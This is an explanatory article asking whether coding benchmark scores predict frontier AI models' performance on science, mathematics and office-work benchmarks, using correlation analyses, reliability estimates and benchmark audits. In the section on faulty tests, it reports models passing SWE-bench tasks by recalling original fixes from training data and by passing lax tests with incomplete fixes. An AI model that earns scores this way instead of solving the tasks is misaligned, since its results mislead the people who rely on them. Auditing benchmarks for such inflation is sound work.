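# Do coding benchmark scores predict how frontier AI models perform in other domains?

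## What the benchmarks measure, and what it means for one to predict another

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers run the same tasks on many models and use the scores to compare them, including across years. Each new frontier model (a general-purpose model at or near the best performance available at its release) now comes with a table of these scores, usually covering programming, science questions, mathematics and some form of office work.

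Programming scores get much of the attention. Code is easy to check, since a program either passes its tests or fails them, and Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) gave that as one attraction of programming tasks in *SWE-bench*. They also called progress on their benchmark a step towards models that are "more practical, intelligent, and autonomous". The evaluation group METR publishes the field's best-known trend line, which tracks the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. METR measures it mostly on software tasks, but many forecasters extend the line to work in general. If coding scores don't carry over to other fields, the result is a forecast about programming rather than general autonomy.

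### The tests

Two of the best-known coding benchmarks come from code repositories, many of them on GitHub, where programmers store code and discuss its faults. For the original SWE-bench, Jimenez and colleagues selected 2,294 changes from about 90,000 proposed to 12 popular Python projects, keeping those that fixed a reported problem and included tests. The model gets the problem report, which averages about 200 words, and the whole codebase, which averages 438,000 lines, and has to write a patch. It succeeds if the tests that used to fail now pass and the older tests still do. Some of the original problems had vague descriptions or tests that were too specific, so OpenAI and the SWE-bench team created a more reliable set, SWE-bench Verified (*Repository Structure-Aware Training Makes SLMs Better Issue Resolver*, 2024).

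*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) is meant to be closer to industrial work than SWE-bench Verified, where 161 of the 500 problems need a change of only one or two lines. Its 1,865 problems come from 41 projects, some of them the private code of startups, and the reference solutions average 107 lines across four files. In one problem, the model has to change Open Library, the Internet Archive's book catalogue, so that it falls back on Google Books when Amazon has no record of a book, and stores nothing if Google returns more than one match.

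On Terminal-Bench, the model works on a whole computer through a terminal, the window where programmers type commands. The tasks need not involve software engineering. In one example from *Terminal-Bench*, a guide by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, the model must fit two peaks in a spectrum of a graphene sample and write their positions, widths and heights to a file. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) reports that version 2.0 has 89 tasks, including some in security, machine learning and system administration. The instructions on the Terminal-Bench site now run version 4.1.0, and scores from different versions aren't directly comparable.

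Knowledge benchmarks look more like exams. GPQA consists of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Experts in the field get about 65% of them right, and skilled outsiders with web access and more than half an hour per question get 34%, according to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026). GPQA Diamond is the subset of 198 that both expert checkers answered correctly and most of the outsiders did not; blind guessing earns 25%. One question, which Inspect Evals' *GPQA* prints with its ready-to-run version of the test, concerns two quantum states that last a billionth and a hundred-millionth of a second. Which of four energy gaps would let a physicist tell them apart? (The largest, a ten-thousandth of an electronvolt. The energy of the shorter-lived state is uncertain by a little under a millionth of an electronvolt, and the other three gaps are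 smaller than that.)

Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) built a harder exam, *Humanity's Last Exam*, after leading models scored above 90% on MMLU, an older test of general academic knowledge. Nearly 1,000 contributors supplied questions, the organisers removed those that models at the time could answer, and 2,500 remained. One is about how many paired tendons a particular small bone in a hummingbird supports.

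The main mathematics benchmark is FrontierMath, a set of 338 original problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, a typical problem would take a researcher in the right branch several hours, and the hardest would take days. A model can reason at length and run Python before it submits a short program that outputs its answer, and it scores either one point or zero on each problem. The first public sample problem is about Artin's primitive root conjecture, which concerns how often the powers of a fixed whole number give every non-zero remainder when divided by a prime. In *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, a contributor to the forum LessWrong noted that the problem made no sense as stated. The problem's author confirmed that a formula was wrong, and it has since been fixed. Many other problems also had errors, and in June 2026 Epoch corrected 135 problems and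 removed 12 more, together 42% of the set.

ARC-AGI tasks require almost no knowledge. François Chollet designed the benchmark in 2019 around small coloured grids. The solver sees a few before-and-after pairs, works out the rule that connects them and applies it to a new grid. A third version, from 2026, replaces the grids with interactive environments.

The remaining benchmarks cover paid work other than programming. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, which take a professional seven hours on average. The model gets a request, often with reference files, and returns a finished piece of work such as a slide deck or a spreadsheet. A professional from the same occupation then compares it with a human's version without being told which is which, and the model's score is the share of comparisons it wins or ties. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika,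 Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a project of the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, was designed to measure how far AI can automate remote work. Tests of this sort are expensive. Each GDPval comparison took an expert more than an hour, so a coding score that could replace these comparisons would save a lot of money.

These kinds of benchmark overlap more than their names suggest. A Terminal-Bench task can be a physics exercise, FrontierMath lets models run Python, and Patwardhan and colleagues gave OpenAI's models a code interpreter for the office tasks. Coding scores may agree with other scores partly because both depend on coding skill.

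### Four meanings of "predict"

People who write that coding predicts the rest can mean at least four things:

1. Models that rank high on coding rank high elsewhere.
2. A coding score fixes a model's score on another benchmark to within a few points.
3. Gains on coding over time come with equal gains elsewhere.
4. Training a model on coding makes it better at other things, an effect that researchers call transfer.

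Any of these can hold while the other three fail. Suppose three models score 40, 50 and 60 on coding and 20, 21 and 70 on legal work. The order is the same on both, but a new model that scores 55 on coding could score anywhere between 21 and 70 on legal work, so its coding score barely narrows the range. Next year, coding scores could rise by 30 points and legal scores by two, with the order unchanged. The pattern could also arise because one rich laboratory outspends its rivals on both subjects, with no transfer of skill between them.

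If every current model scores between 91 and 94 on a knowledge test, with almost no room left to improve, a forecaster who knows a model's coding score can predict its knowledge score to within a few points. But she could do just as well without the coding score. Her forecasts would be accurate even if coding scores didn't predict how the models rank on the knowledge test and coding skill didn't transfer to knowledge. To show that coding scores predict other scores, forecasts that use them must be more accurate than forecasts that ignore them.

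Coding and mathematics scores can rise equally even if the laboratory that leads on one does badly on the other. For example, laboratories could add 20 points a year to both because they hire equally for both, while the laboratory that leads on coding each year comes last on mathematics, 30 points behind. Equal gains in points also may not be equal improvements. One point on SWE-bench Verified is five more problems solved out of 500, while one point on GDPval is one more comparison in a hundred that a model wins or ties against a professional, and nobody has a way to convert between the two.

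Coding practice can improve a model's performance in other domains without making its coding score a useful predictor of that performance. Suppose every ten points gained through coding practice bring one point on legal work as well. If one laboratory also pays lawyers for training material, its model can lead on law and trail on coding, while legal scores in general rise slowly and coding scores rise quickly.

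The reverse situation matters more in practice. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes a scenario in which the abilities are unrelated but customers want all of them, so developers work on each separately. Scores would then rise together much as they would if there were one underlying ability. It is hard to distinguish these two explanations from a table of scores, but training experiments can do so, at least in principle.

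Which claim someone needs depends on how they will use the scores. Someone choosing between current models needs only the claim about rank, while someone filling in a missing score needs the much stricter claim about points. A forecaster who infers general autonomy from a trend in coding scores needs gains in other domains to keep pace with gains in coding. If she argues that automated programming will itself improve the other abilities, she needs transfer as well. But the evidence people usually cite is a correlation between models' scores, which bears most directly on rank.

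### Correlation and saturation

Pearson's correlation, r, measures how closely pairs of scores follow a straight line. If x is a model's coding score, y its knowledge score, and x̄ and ȳ the averages over all models, then

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[ Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)² ]

The correlation, r, lies between −1 and 1. Its square is the variance explained, the share of the variation in models' knowledge scores that the best straight-line fit to their coding scores accounts for. A correlation of 0.7 explains only about half of the variance (0.49), and it reduces the typical prediction error by even less. The error falls to √(1 − r²) of what it would be if the forecaster always guessed the average, or about 71% when r = 0.7. If knowledge scores typically lie 15 points from their average, predicting them from coding scores leaves a typical error of about 11 points when r = 0.7 and 6.5 points when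 r = 0.9.

Rank correlation, or Spearman's ρ, is the same calculation on places in the order instead of scores. For n models without ties it reduces to

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

where d is the gap between a model's place on one benchmark and its place on the other. Because only the order counts, ρ can reach 1 even when the relation between the scores is a curve. Epoch AI uses it for that reason in its own comparison of benchmarks, where the median pair stands at 0.73: progress does not run in straight lines, and scores bunch up near the ceiling.

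A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so near the top that it no longer separates them. GPQA Diamond is nearly saturated. In December 2025 Inspect Evals measured 93% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, with a standard error of 1.8 points. Two models at 92% and 94% would differ by about four questions out of 198, and chance could easily reverse their order. Saturation therefore weakens the correlation between benchmarks among the newest models, whatever their skills. It also distorts comparisons of progress, because scores on an unsaturated coding benchmark will seem to rise faster than scores on a saturated knowledge test. Very low scores cause a similar problem, and Phan and colleagues warn against reading much into small changes near zero on their exam.

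Noise and test conditions also limit how well one score can predict another. Two human experts who judge the same GDPval comparison agree only 71% of the time, so even a perfect measure of the underlying skill would not correlate perfectly with the score. GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting scored 25.9% on the public problems of SWE-bench Pro when Deng and colleagues capped each attempt at $2, and 41.8% in their main run. Anyone who claims to predict another score from GPT-5's SWE-bench Pro score "to within a few points" has to specify which result they used.

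### Six invented models

The most important trap in all this is the choice of models. The six below are invented, three from 2024 and three from 2026.

| Invented model | Year | Coding | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2024 | 20 | 50 |
| B | 2024 | 25 | 40 |
| C | 2024 | 30 | 45 |
| D | 2026 | 80 | 88 |
| E | 2026 | 85 | 92 |
| F | 2026 | 90 | 85 |

Ranked from lowest to highest, the 2024 models A, B and C place 1, 2 and 3 on coding and 3, 1 and 2 on knowledge. The gaps between their ranks are 2, 1 and 1, their squares add up to 6, and ρ = 1 − 36/24 = −0.5. The 2026 models have gaps of 1, 1 and 2, so ρ is again −0.5. In both years the models that do better on coding tend, if anything, to do worse on knowledge, and the best 2026 model on coding comes last on knowledge.

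Pooling all six models leaves the gap between each model's two ranks unchanged, because every 2026 model sits above every 2024 model on both tests. The squared gaps add up to 12, but n is now 6, so ρ = 1 − 72/210, or about 0.66. Pearson's r is even higher at 0.97, which an analyst could truthfully report as 94% of variance explained. The pooled figures are high because scores differ far more between the two years than within either year, and the agreement they show does not exist among models of the same year.

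With three models and no ties, ρ can only be −1, −0.5, 0.5 or 1, so a single value of −0.5 is no evidence of a real trade-off between coding and knowledge. The 0.66 correctly reflects that newer models beat older ones on both tests, but it doesn't help someone choose between D, E and F.

Real data have the same problem. Epoch AI cautions that models released far apart in time will rank in the same order on almost any benchmark. The models with METR time horizons in its data run from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025, and a spread that wide yields high correlations with other benchmarks that span many years. Fiction.liveBench, a reading test, covers only models released since December 2024, so their rankings can more easily differ from one benchmark to another. A lower correlation there may only mean that the models were released closer together, not that reading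 fiction is a separate skill.

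## How closely coding scores track other scores, pair by pair

Epoch AI compared the benchmarks in its public database two at a time, calculating the rank correlation across the models with scores on both tests. Most models have scores on only some of the tests, so Epoch limited the comparison to a set of benchmarks in which every pair had at least five models in common. The set includes METR's time horizons, FrontierMath and the reading test Fiction.liveBench. The median correlation between pairs was 0.73.

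Epoch also sorted the benchmarks by hand into mathematics, coding, reasoning and "other". The median correlation is 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. Epoch's web page is inconsistent about these figures. It counts 17 benchmarks in one paragraph and 15 in another, calls 0.73 first a median and then an average, and assigns 0.68 to same-category pairs when describing the method. The version in Epoch AI's newsletter has 15 benchmarks, with 0.79 within categories and 0.68 across them. Only the newsletter's assignment fits the web page's conclusion that correlations are nearly as high across categories as within them.

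A correlation of 0.79 explains 62% of the variance in models' ranks, and one of 0.68 explains 46%. A coding score is therefore a somewhat worse predictor of a model's mathematics rank than a second mathematics score. This assumes that coding behaves like the other categories, since Epoch's summary gives no separate median for coding against the rest.

Comparing models from different years inflates these correlations, as the invented models showed. Epoch warns that each correlation rests on few models, and that the models on a given benchmark aren't a random sample. With only five models, two unrelated tests would still produce a rank correlation of 0.7 or more about 12% of the time, because 14 of the 120 possible orders do so. The 15 benchmarks make 105 pairs, but only about 20 of those can fall within a category if the four categories are similar in size. Some of those 20 are pairs of "other"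 benchmarks, which may have no subject in common. The gap between 0.79 and 0.68 could therefore be larger or smaller than it looks.

The benchmarks also correlate with Epoch's overall capability index (median 0.90, range 0.46 to 0.96). Much of that correlation arises because Epoch computes the index from those same benchmarks.

### SWE-bench Verified against GPQA Diamond

In the single-author preprint *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models*, Amin (2026) looked at one pair, SWE-bench Verified and GPQA Diamond, in much more detail. Amin ran no tests and collected the scores from model cards, technical reports and leaderboards. Most are the laboratories' own figures. The data cover 34 models that 10 laboratories released between June 2024 and March 2026, but 18 of the models come from Anthropic or OpenAI, and five laboratories contribute only one each.

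The correlation is 0.72, which explains about half of the variance, and the best-fitting line is

GPQA = 0.513 × SWE + 46.4

A model that scores 80 on SWE-bench Verified should therefore score about 87 on GPQA Diamond (41.0 + 46.4). The 95% prediction interval, which should contain the scores of 19 out of 20 such models, extends 16.2 points either side, from about 71 to nearly 104. Scores can't exceed 100, so the forecast is effectively "at least 71". Of the 34 models, 27 scored higher than that, including some that solved fewer than half of the coding problems.

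The slope is also less certain than the preprint suggests. Amin reports it as 0.513 ± 0.08 and calls this a 95% interval, but the scores in the preprint's table give about ± 0.18.

On this data, using coding scores modestly improves forecasts of GPQA scores. Guessing the average GPQA score, 79.7, for every model would typically miss by 11.9 points, while the regression line based on coding scores typically misses by 8.2.

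That comparison slightly overstates how well the line predicts, because Amin fitted it to the same models. In a harder test, Amin left out one laboratory at a time, fitted the line to all the other laboratories' models and predicted the missing laboratory's GPQA scores from its coding scores. Across the four laboratories with at least three models, the average error was 9.2 points. The table compares those errors with the errors from ignoring coding and guessing the average GPQA score of the other laboratories' models. The right-hand column is calculated from Amin's list of scores.

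| Laboratory left out | Average error, using coding scores | Average error, ignoring them |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6.5 | 9.0 |
| Google | 7.3 | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek | 10.6 | 7.2 |
| Anthropic | 12.4 | 14.1 |
| Average of the four | 9.2 | 10.5 |

Coding scores improve the forecast by 1.3 points on average but make it worse for DeepSeek. DeepSeek's early models were much better at science questions than at fixing code, so a line fitted to the other laboratories' models underestimates their science scores. When Amin fitted a separate line to each laboratory, a 10-point gain in coding went with a gain of 11.5 points on GPQA at Google and 2.3 at DeepSeek.

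Five models came out after Amin fixed the line, and all five fall within its prediction interval. This is only weak support for the line, since the interval starts near 71 and almost any good model would fall within it. The line's predictions of their GPQA scores were off by 2.0 points on average. Guessing 87.8 for all five, the average GPQA score of the 15 earlier models that score above 76 on coding, would have been off by 2.6. One of the five, GLM-5.1, is listed with the same two scores as its predecessor GLM-5, so it may not be a new test of the line.

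### Why the line fails among the leaders

A line like this can rank models whose scores are far apart and still be nearly useless among the best models, because the gaps between those models are smaller while its errors stay about the same size. If two models are 50 points apart on coding, the line puts them about 26 points apart on GPQA. Its forecast for each model is typically off by 8.2 points, so its forecast of the gap is typically off by about 11.6 (8.2 × √2). If the errors follow a bell curve, the better coder will also have the higher GPQA score about 99% of the time. That falls to 81% when the models are 20 points apart on coding, and to 52%, barely better than chance, when they are one point apart.

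Buyers and forecasters mostly compare models of the last kind. Of the 34 models used to fit the line, the five best at coding score between 80.0 and 80.9, a difference of four or five problems out of 500. The line predicts that their GPQA scores will be within half a point of one another, but the actual scores range from 85.2 to 94.3.

Among the 15 of the 34 models that score above 76 on coding, the correlation between coding and GPQA scores is about 0.02. This is partly due to Claude Sonnet 4.6, which scored 79.6 on coding and only 74.1 on GPQA. Without it the correlation is about 0.25. With so few models, neither figure is precise, and the true correlation could be moderate. Amin reports that the lowest correlation in any subset tried was 0.65, but all of those subsets mix weak models with strong ones.

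The table lists GPT-5.4 twice, once at its standard setting and once at a higher setting that lets it compute for longer before it answers. Its coding score is 77.2 at both settings, but its GPQA score is 84.2 at the standard setting and 92.0 at the higher one, so the coding score alone can't predict both GPQA scores.

The coding scores were also becoming less useful for telling models apart. According to OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI also audited 27.6% of the benchmark, made up of problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of those problems had tests that reject correct solutions. That means at least 82 of the 500 problems are faulty, so a gap of four or five problems between two leading models is weak evidence that one is better.

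Nine of the models also have scores on Humanity's Last Exam. Among these, coding scores correlate at 0.65 with GPQA and with Humanity's Last Exam, while the two exams correlate with each other at 0.89. This pattern would be expected if coding were somewhat separate from academic knowledge, but nine models are too few to establish it.

### Small programming tests and agentic scores

Many coding benchmarks are much simpler than SWE-bench. For each problem in HumanEval and MBPP, the model writes one short function in a single attempt, without tools or a codebase to explore. These static tests are cheap to run. SWE-bench Verified is agentic, meaning the model works through many steps with tools, and *PACE* (2026) estimates that running Claude Sonnet 4.5 on it costs $1.19 per problem, or about $600 for the full set.

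Labs would particularly like a cheap substitute for SWE-bench when they choose which base model to develop. A base model has learned to continue text, but it gets little practice following instructions or using tools until post-training, which is expensive. SWE-bench can't help with the choice because a base model usually can't use the tools. Yu, Bukharin and colleagues (2026) ran six base models on SWE-bench Verified in *Before They Can Solve*, an NVIDIA study, and five solved nothing. The post-trained versions of those five scored between 38.8% and 80.6%.

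*APTBench* (Qin, Xi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether base models' scores on static tests predicted the finished versions' scores on agentic tests, using up to 12 models depending on which scores were public. The static tests covered general knowledge (MMLU and BBH), school and competition mathematics (GSM8K and MATH) and programming (EvalPlus, which combines stricter versions of HumanEval and MBPP). The agentic tests were SWE-bench Verified, Terminal-Bench and two customer-service simulations, one for a shop and one for an airline.

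The correlations were generally weak, and most were negative. Six models with MMLU scores between 86 and 88 differed by as much as 30 points on SWE-bench Verified. GLM-4.5 scored below 80 on GSM8K, while DeepSeek-V3.1 and Kimi-K2 scored above 92, yet all three had similar SWE-bench scores. EvalPlus, the programming test, was no better a predictor than the others. DeepSeek-V3 scored poorly on it but very well in both customer-service simulations.

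Qin and colleagues were introducing a benchmark of their own, so they had an interest in showing that the old ones failed. But Yu and colleagues found much the same a year later with ten newer pairs of base and finished models. They compared six static programming scores with the finished models' agentic scores:

| Static test (base model) | Task | Rank correlation with SWE-bench Verified | Rank correlation with Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
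|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | Write a short function | −0.39 | −0.57 |
| MBPP | Write a short function | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| CRUXEval, input | Work out a program's input | 0.39 | 0.20 |
| LiveCodeBench | Solve competition problems | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| CRUXEval, output | Work out a program's output | 0.76 | 0.52 |
| RepoBench | Complete code using other files | 0.83 | 0.51 |

With ten models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.65 before it is unlikely to be due to chance, so the negative correlations for HumanEval don't show that models that are good at writing functions are bad agents. Only two tests correlate that strongly with SWE-bench, and none does with Terminal-Bench.

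Yu and colleagues attribute the weak results to a narrow range of scores. The base models' MBPP scores run only from 67.2 to 86.0, while the finished models' SWE-bench scores run from 38.8 to 80.6. This is probably part of the explanation, but it can't be all of it, because RepoBench scores span an even narrower range, from 73.2 to 82.8, and predict best. The content of the test seems to matter too, since completing code across several files has more in common with repairing a codebase than writing a short function does.

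Post-training complicates the comparison because each laboratory does it differently, and a good recipe could raise the scores of a mediocre base model. Yu and colleagues checked this on a small scale by giving three base models identical further training. The three then scored 28.5, 53.1 and 61.2 on SWE-bench, in the same order as their public versions. So the base model matters a good deal, and the problem is at least partly in how the static tests measure it.

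The replacement that Qin and colleagues propose is a set of multiple-choice and completion questions made from records of agents at work. For example, a question shows the first steps of a repair and asks for the next one. Half the questions are about software and half are about "deep research", which means searching the web and writing up the findings. When Yu and colleagues gave these questions to their ten base models, scores on the software half had a rank correlation of 0.88 with later SWE-bench Verified scores. The research half predicted those coding scores about as well, with a correlation of 0.90.

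This correlation could mean that both kinds of work draw on a common ability, or only that stronger models do better at most things. Flaws in the questions make it hard to attribute the correlation to any particular skill. Yu and colleagues ran an automated review of 1,682 of the software questions, which rejected 43% because the official answer was wrong or another option was equally right. In one question, options A and C both read "I need to run the script again", but only A was scored as correct. Even with these flaws, the test can rank ten models of very different strength.

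*PACE* offers some evidence that static tests can predict agentic scores. It selects individual questions from non-agentic benchmarks and uses the answers to forecast a model's scores on four agentic benchmarks. When the researchers left out one model at a time and predicted its scores from the rest, the average error was under 4 points, the rank correlation was above 0.80, and about 85% of model pairs were in the right order. The method cost less than 1% as much as the full tests. Static questions may therefore contain useful information that is lost when a benchmark averages them all into one score. However, questions selected because they predict today's models may work less well on future ones, and the result is not evidence that HumanEval's overall score predicts well.

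### Coding scores and paid work

There is less evidence linking coding to other kinds of paid work. Qin and colleagues found that a few models did well on nearly every agentic test they examined. GLM-4.5 was in the top group on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench and also ranked high in the customer-service simulations, and Kimi-K2 did well on both SWE-bench and customer service. They suggest that these models may share a general "agentic ability". If so, an agentic coding score would predict performance on office work better than a static coding score does, but the evidence for this comes from a few models from one year.

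*A fast and loose clustering of LLM benchmarks*, an informal analysis on the forum LessWrong, finds a similar pattern. It uses Epoch's data to group 27 benchmarks by how similarly models perform on them. Two benchmarks count as close if the models that took both score similarly relative to each benchmark's average. Three different grouping procedures all put SWE-bench Verified with Terminal-Bench, GDPval (the comparison with professionals in 44 occupations), a test of multi-step tasks across several applications, a website-building contest and chess puzzles. GPQA Diamond was in another group, with competition mathematics and a game of guessing where a photograph was taken.

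By this analysis, SWE-bench Verified resembles office work more than science exams, which would help anyone trying to forecast GDPval scores from coding scores. But the groups don't reliably follow subject matter. Several harder coding tests were grouped with Humanity's Last Exam, FrontierMath and the ARC-AGI puzzles, and the author's only explanation was that these are recent, difficult tests that older models do badly on. Some pairs of benchmarks had very few models in common, and the author has little confidence that the groups will last.

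*Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (2026) generated a separate test for each occupation and compared models' scores on it with their GDPval scores for the same occupation. The rank correlation averaged 0.67, slightly lower than the median Epoch found for benchmarks from different categories. The occupation-specific tests did at least as well as general capability benchmarks in most comparisons, although only seven of nine results were statistically significant. Since tests written for specific occupations predict GDPval rankings only this well, a coding test can't be expected to do much better.

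Even within software, a higher benchmark score doesn't always mean that users prefer the model. *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (2025) collected people's ratings of coding agents that ran on different models. It sorted the work into types that matched seven agentic benchmarks, then compared the change in ratings with the change in benchmark scores when one model replaced another. The two changes correlated at 0.66 from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude 4 Sonnet, and at −0.11 from Claude 4 Sonnet to GPT-5. Seven benchmarks are too few to confidently distinguish either figure from chance. Ratings and benchmark scores agreed best for writing tests and administrative tasks, rather than for the bug-fixing that SWE-bench measures.

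## How well coding benchmarks agree with one another

A coding score can fail to predict a science score because coding and science are different skills, or because the score is a poor measurement of coding. Psychologists met the same problem with mental tests, and in 1904 Charles Spearman, who also devised the rank correlation, worked out how much measurement error weakens a correlation. A test's reliability, R, is the share of the variation in its scores that reflects real differences rather than error. For two tests x and y,

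r(observed) = r(true) × √(Rx · Ry)

*Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) estimates the reliability of SWE-bench Verified from how consistently systems perform across its problems. Reliability is 0.994 across all 134 entries on the public leaderboard, but only 0.475 across the top ten. If coding and chemistry skill had a true correlation of 0.9 and the chemistry test had a reliability of 0.9, the observed correlation among the top ten would be 0.9 × √(0.475 × 0.9), or about 0.59. Coding would seem to explain 35% of the variance in chemistry instead of 81%.

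Error of this size reduces a correlation by about a third. That could explain some of the drop from 0.72 to 0.02 among the strongest models in Amin's data, but it is unlikely to explain all of it.

### Why the leaderboard can't order its leaders

Liu and colleagues compared SWE-bench entries problem by problem, using the leaderboard as it stood on 30 July 2026. They ran no models, since SWE-bench's maintainers publish which problems each entry solved. The entries on Verified date from 2023 to 2025 and solve between 2 and 396 of the 500 problems. Each entry pairs a model with a scaffold, the program that gives the model tools and controls its steps.

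The top two entries each solve 396 problems, 378 of them in common, so each solves 18 that the other misses. The study compares entries with an exact McNemar test, which uses only such disagreements and checks whether they favour one entry more than coin tosses would, and an 18–18 split favours neither. Further down, neighbouring entries typically disagree on about 61 problems, while their totals differ by one. None of the 29 neighbouring pairs in the top thirty differs significantly at the usual 5% level, and the smallest p-value is 0.545.

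The same test does find large differences. On the original 2,294-problem benchmark, where scores run from 0.2% to 52.6%, it separates 14 of 23 neighbouring pairs. Within Verified's top thirty, it separates 194 of the 435 possible pairs, or 41 after a strict correction for running so many tests. Liu and colleagues therefore suggest reading the top thirty as two or three groups. They also note that failing to separate two entries doesn't prove they are equal.

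The top ten are hard to separate because they solve many of the same problems. All ten solve 285 and none solves another 51, so only the remaining 164 can distinguish them. Adding problems of the same kind would help very little, because telling apart a typical pair of neighbours near the top would take about 26,000.

The scaffold is a bigger worry for predicting other abilities from these scores. Claude 3.5 Sonnet appears with nine scaffolds and solves between 168 and 317 problems, a range of 29.8 percentage points, while the top thirty entries span 8.8 points. The scaffold may not cause all of that difference, because teams choose their model and scaffold together and put in different amounts of work. But a forecaster who treats one leaderboard entry as the model's coding score could be off by more than the gap between most leading models.

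The study's entries stop in 2025, and the newest models' scores have since spread further apart. *Apodex 1.1* (2026), a report on a model of that name, lists Claude Opus 5 at 92.2% on SWE-bench Verified and Kimi K3 at 80.8%. That gap of 57 problems is far too large to be chance if the two models ran under similar conditions.

### Faulty tests and remembered answers

Claude Opus 5's score corresponds to passing 461 of the 500 problems, but at least 82 of the 500 have the kinds of fault that OpenAI found in its audit. Even if the model solved all 418 others, it must have passed at least 43 of the faulty ones.

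OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) suggests how that can happen. It reports an audit of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each problem. In 35.5% of the problems, the tests require details that the description never mentions. One set of tests imports a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct fix that gives the function any other name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests check for features that the description leaves out. For example, a problem from SymPy, a mathematics library, describes one bug, but the original change fixed three and the tests cover all three.

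A model can pass such tests if it remembers the original fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. The tests for one of them, a task from the web framework Django, require a parameter that the problem doesn't call for, and the model's reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from a later Django release. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about every problem in the benchmark. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem text for at least some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when given little more than the task's ID.

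Liu and colleagues tested for memorisation differently, by comparing older problems with newer ones, and found no sign of it. Older problems have had more time to get into training data, but the top ten entries solve them no more often. Age is only a rough indicator of whether a problem was in the training data, though, and OpenAI's evidence is more direct.

Spearman's formula doesn't correct for memorised answers, because it assumes errors on the two tests are unrelated. If one laboratory's training data contain answers to both SWE-bench and a science exam, its model scores too high on both, and the observed correlation could be higher than the true one.

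OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, in which it had found much less contamination. The Center for AI Safety made the same switch on its public dashboard, according to its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. OpenAI then audited Pro after frontier models' scores on Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher checked them and judged 200 broken (27.4% of the benchmark). A separate panel of engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and has withdrawn its recommendation.

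If about 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3% must have earned at least ten of those points on broken tasks. Some of the ten probably come from tasks whose tests were too lax and accepted an incomplete fix, which was the engineers' most common verdict on 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks.

No single benchmark has replaced the two. OpenAI named no successor and asked for tests that experienced developers write specifically to evaluate models. Some already exist. Yu and colleagues describe DeepSWE, which has original tasks in several programming languages and purpose-built checks. They also describe FrontierCode, which has tasks written by project maintainers and requires code good enough to merge.

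Developers now tend to report scores on several coding benchmarks. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives scores on Terminal-Bench 2.1, SWE-bench Multilingual (problems in nine programming languages), SWE Atlas (questions about codebases) and a revised SWE-Bench Pro, and still includes SWE-bench Verified. The revised Pro leaves out ambiguous tasks and keeps only those that at least two of five model families had failed. The two models with scores on both versions do better on the revised one (76.5 against 66.1, and 56.9 against 54.3), although it should be harder. Broken tasks in the old version could explain this. The first of these models also scores 81.6 on SWE-bench Verified but only 31.8 on SWE Atlas.

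### Agreement across coding benchmarks

With several coding benchmarks in use, it matters whether they put models in the same order. Yu and colleagues list scores on three of them for the ten finished models in their study of base models. They don't report how well the three agree, but their table gives these rank correlations:

| Pair of benchmarks | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Multilingual | 0.96 |
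| SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 0.83 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual and Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 0.81 |

All three correlations are above the 0.79 that Epoch found for a typical pair of benchmarks in the same category, and with ten models, none is likely to be due to chance. The two tests with the same format agree most closely. However, the ten models differ widely in ability, which makes a high correlation easy to get.

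Even with a correlation of 0.96, predictions of a model's score can be off by many points. Google's Gemma 4 26B scores 52.0% on Verified and 17.3% on Multilingual. Its rank only falls from ninth to tenth, so the drop barely affects the rank correlation. A straight line fitted to the other nine models would predict a Multilingual score of about 42%, 25 points too high. Yu and colleagues say Gemma is why the ordinary correlations with Multilingual are lower than the rank correlations, but they don't explain why it does so badly there.

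Terminal-Bench changes the order more. Kimi K2 is fourth of the ten on Verified and eighth on Terminal-Bench. It leads NVIDIA's Nemotron Ultra by 0.6 points on the first and trails it by 19.1 on the second. Among stronger models, the table in *Apodex 1.1* puts Claude Opus 5 11.4 points ahead of Kimi K3 on Verified and 11.0 points behind it on Terminal-Bench 2.1. The table takes the highest reported score for each model, so the settings may differ, and scaffolds alone can make a difference of that size. Still, someone using these scores to predict which of the two models is better at another task would get opposite answers from the two tests.

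### Gains from tuning to one benchmark

Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability*, object to the common inference in research papers that a model has become better at coding because its SWE-bench score rose after training on records of agents fixing GitHub problems. A SWE-bench score depends on finding the right files, writing the patch, using the tools and following the expected format, and a higher total doesn't show which of these improved. If general coding ability had improved, the model should also do better on other programming tasks.

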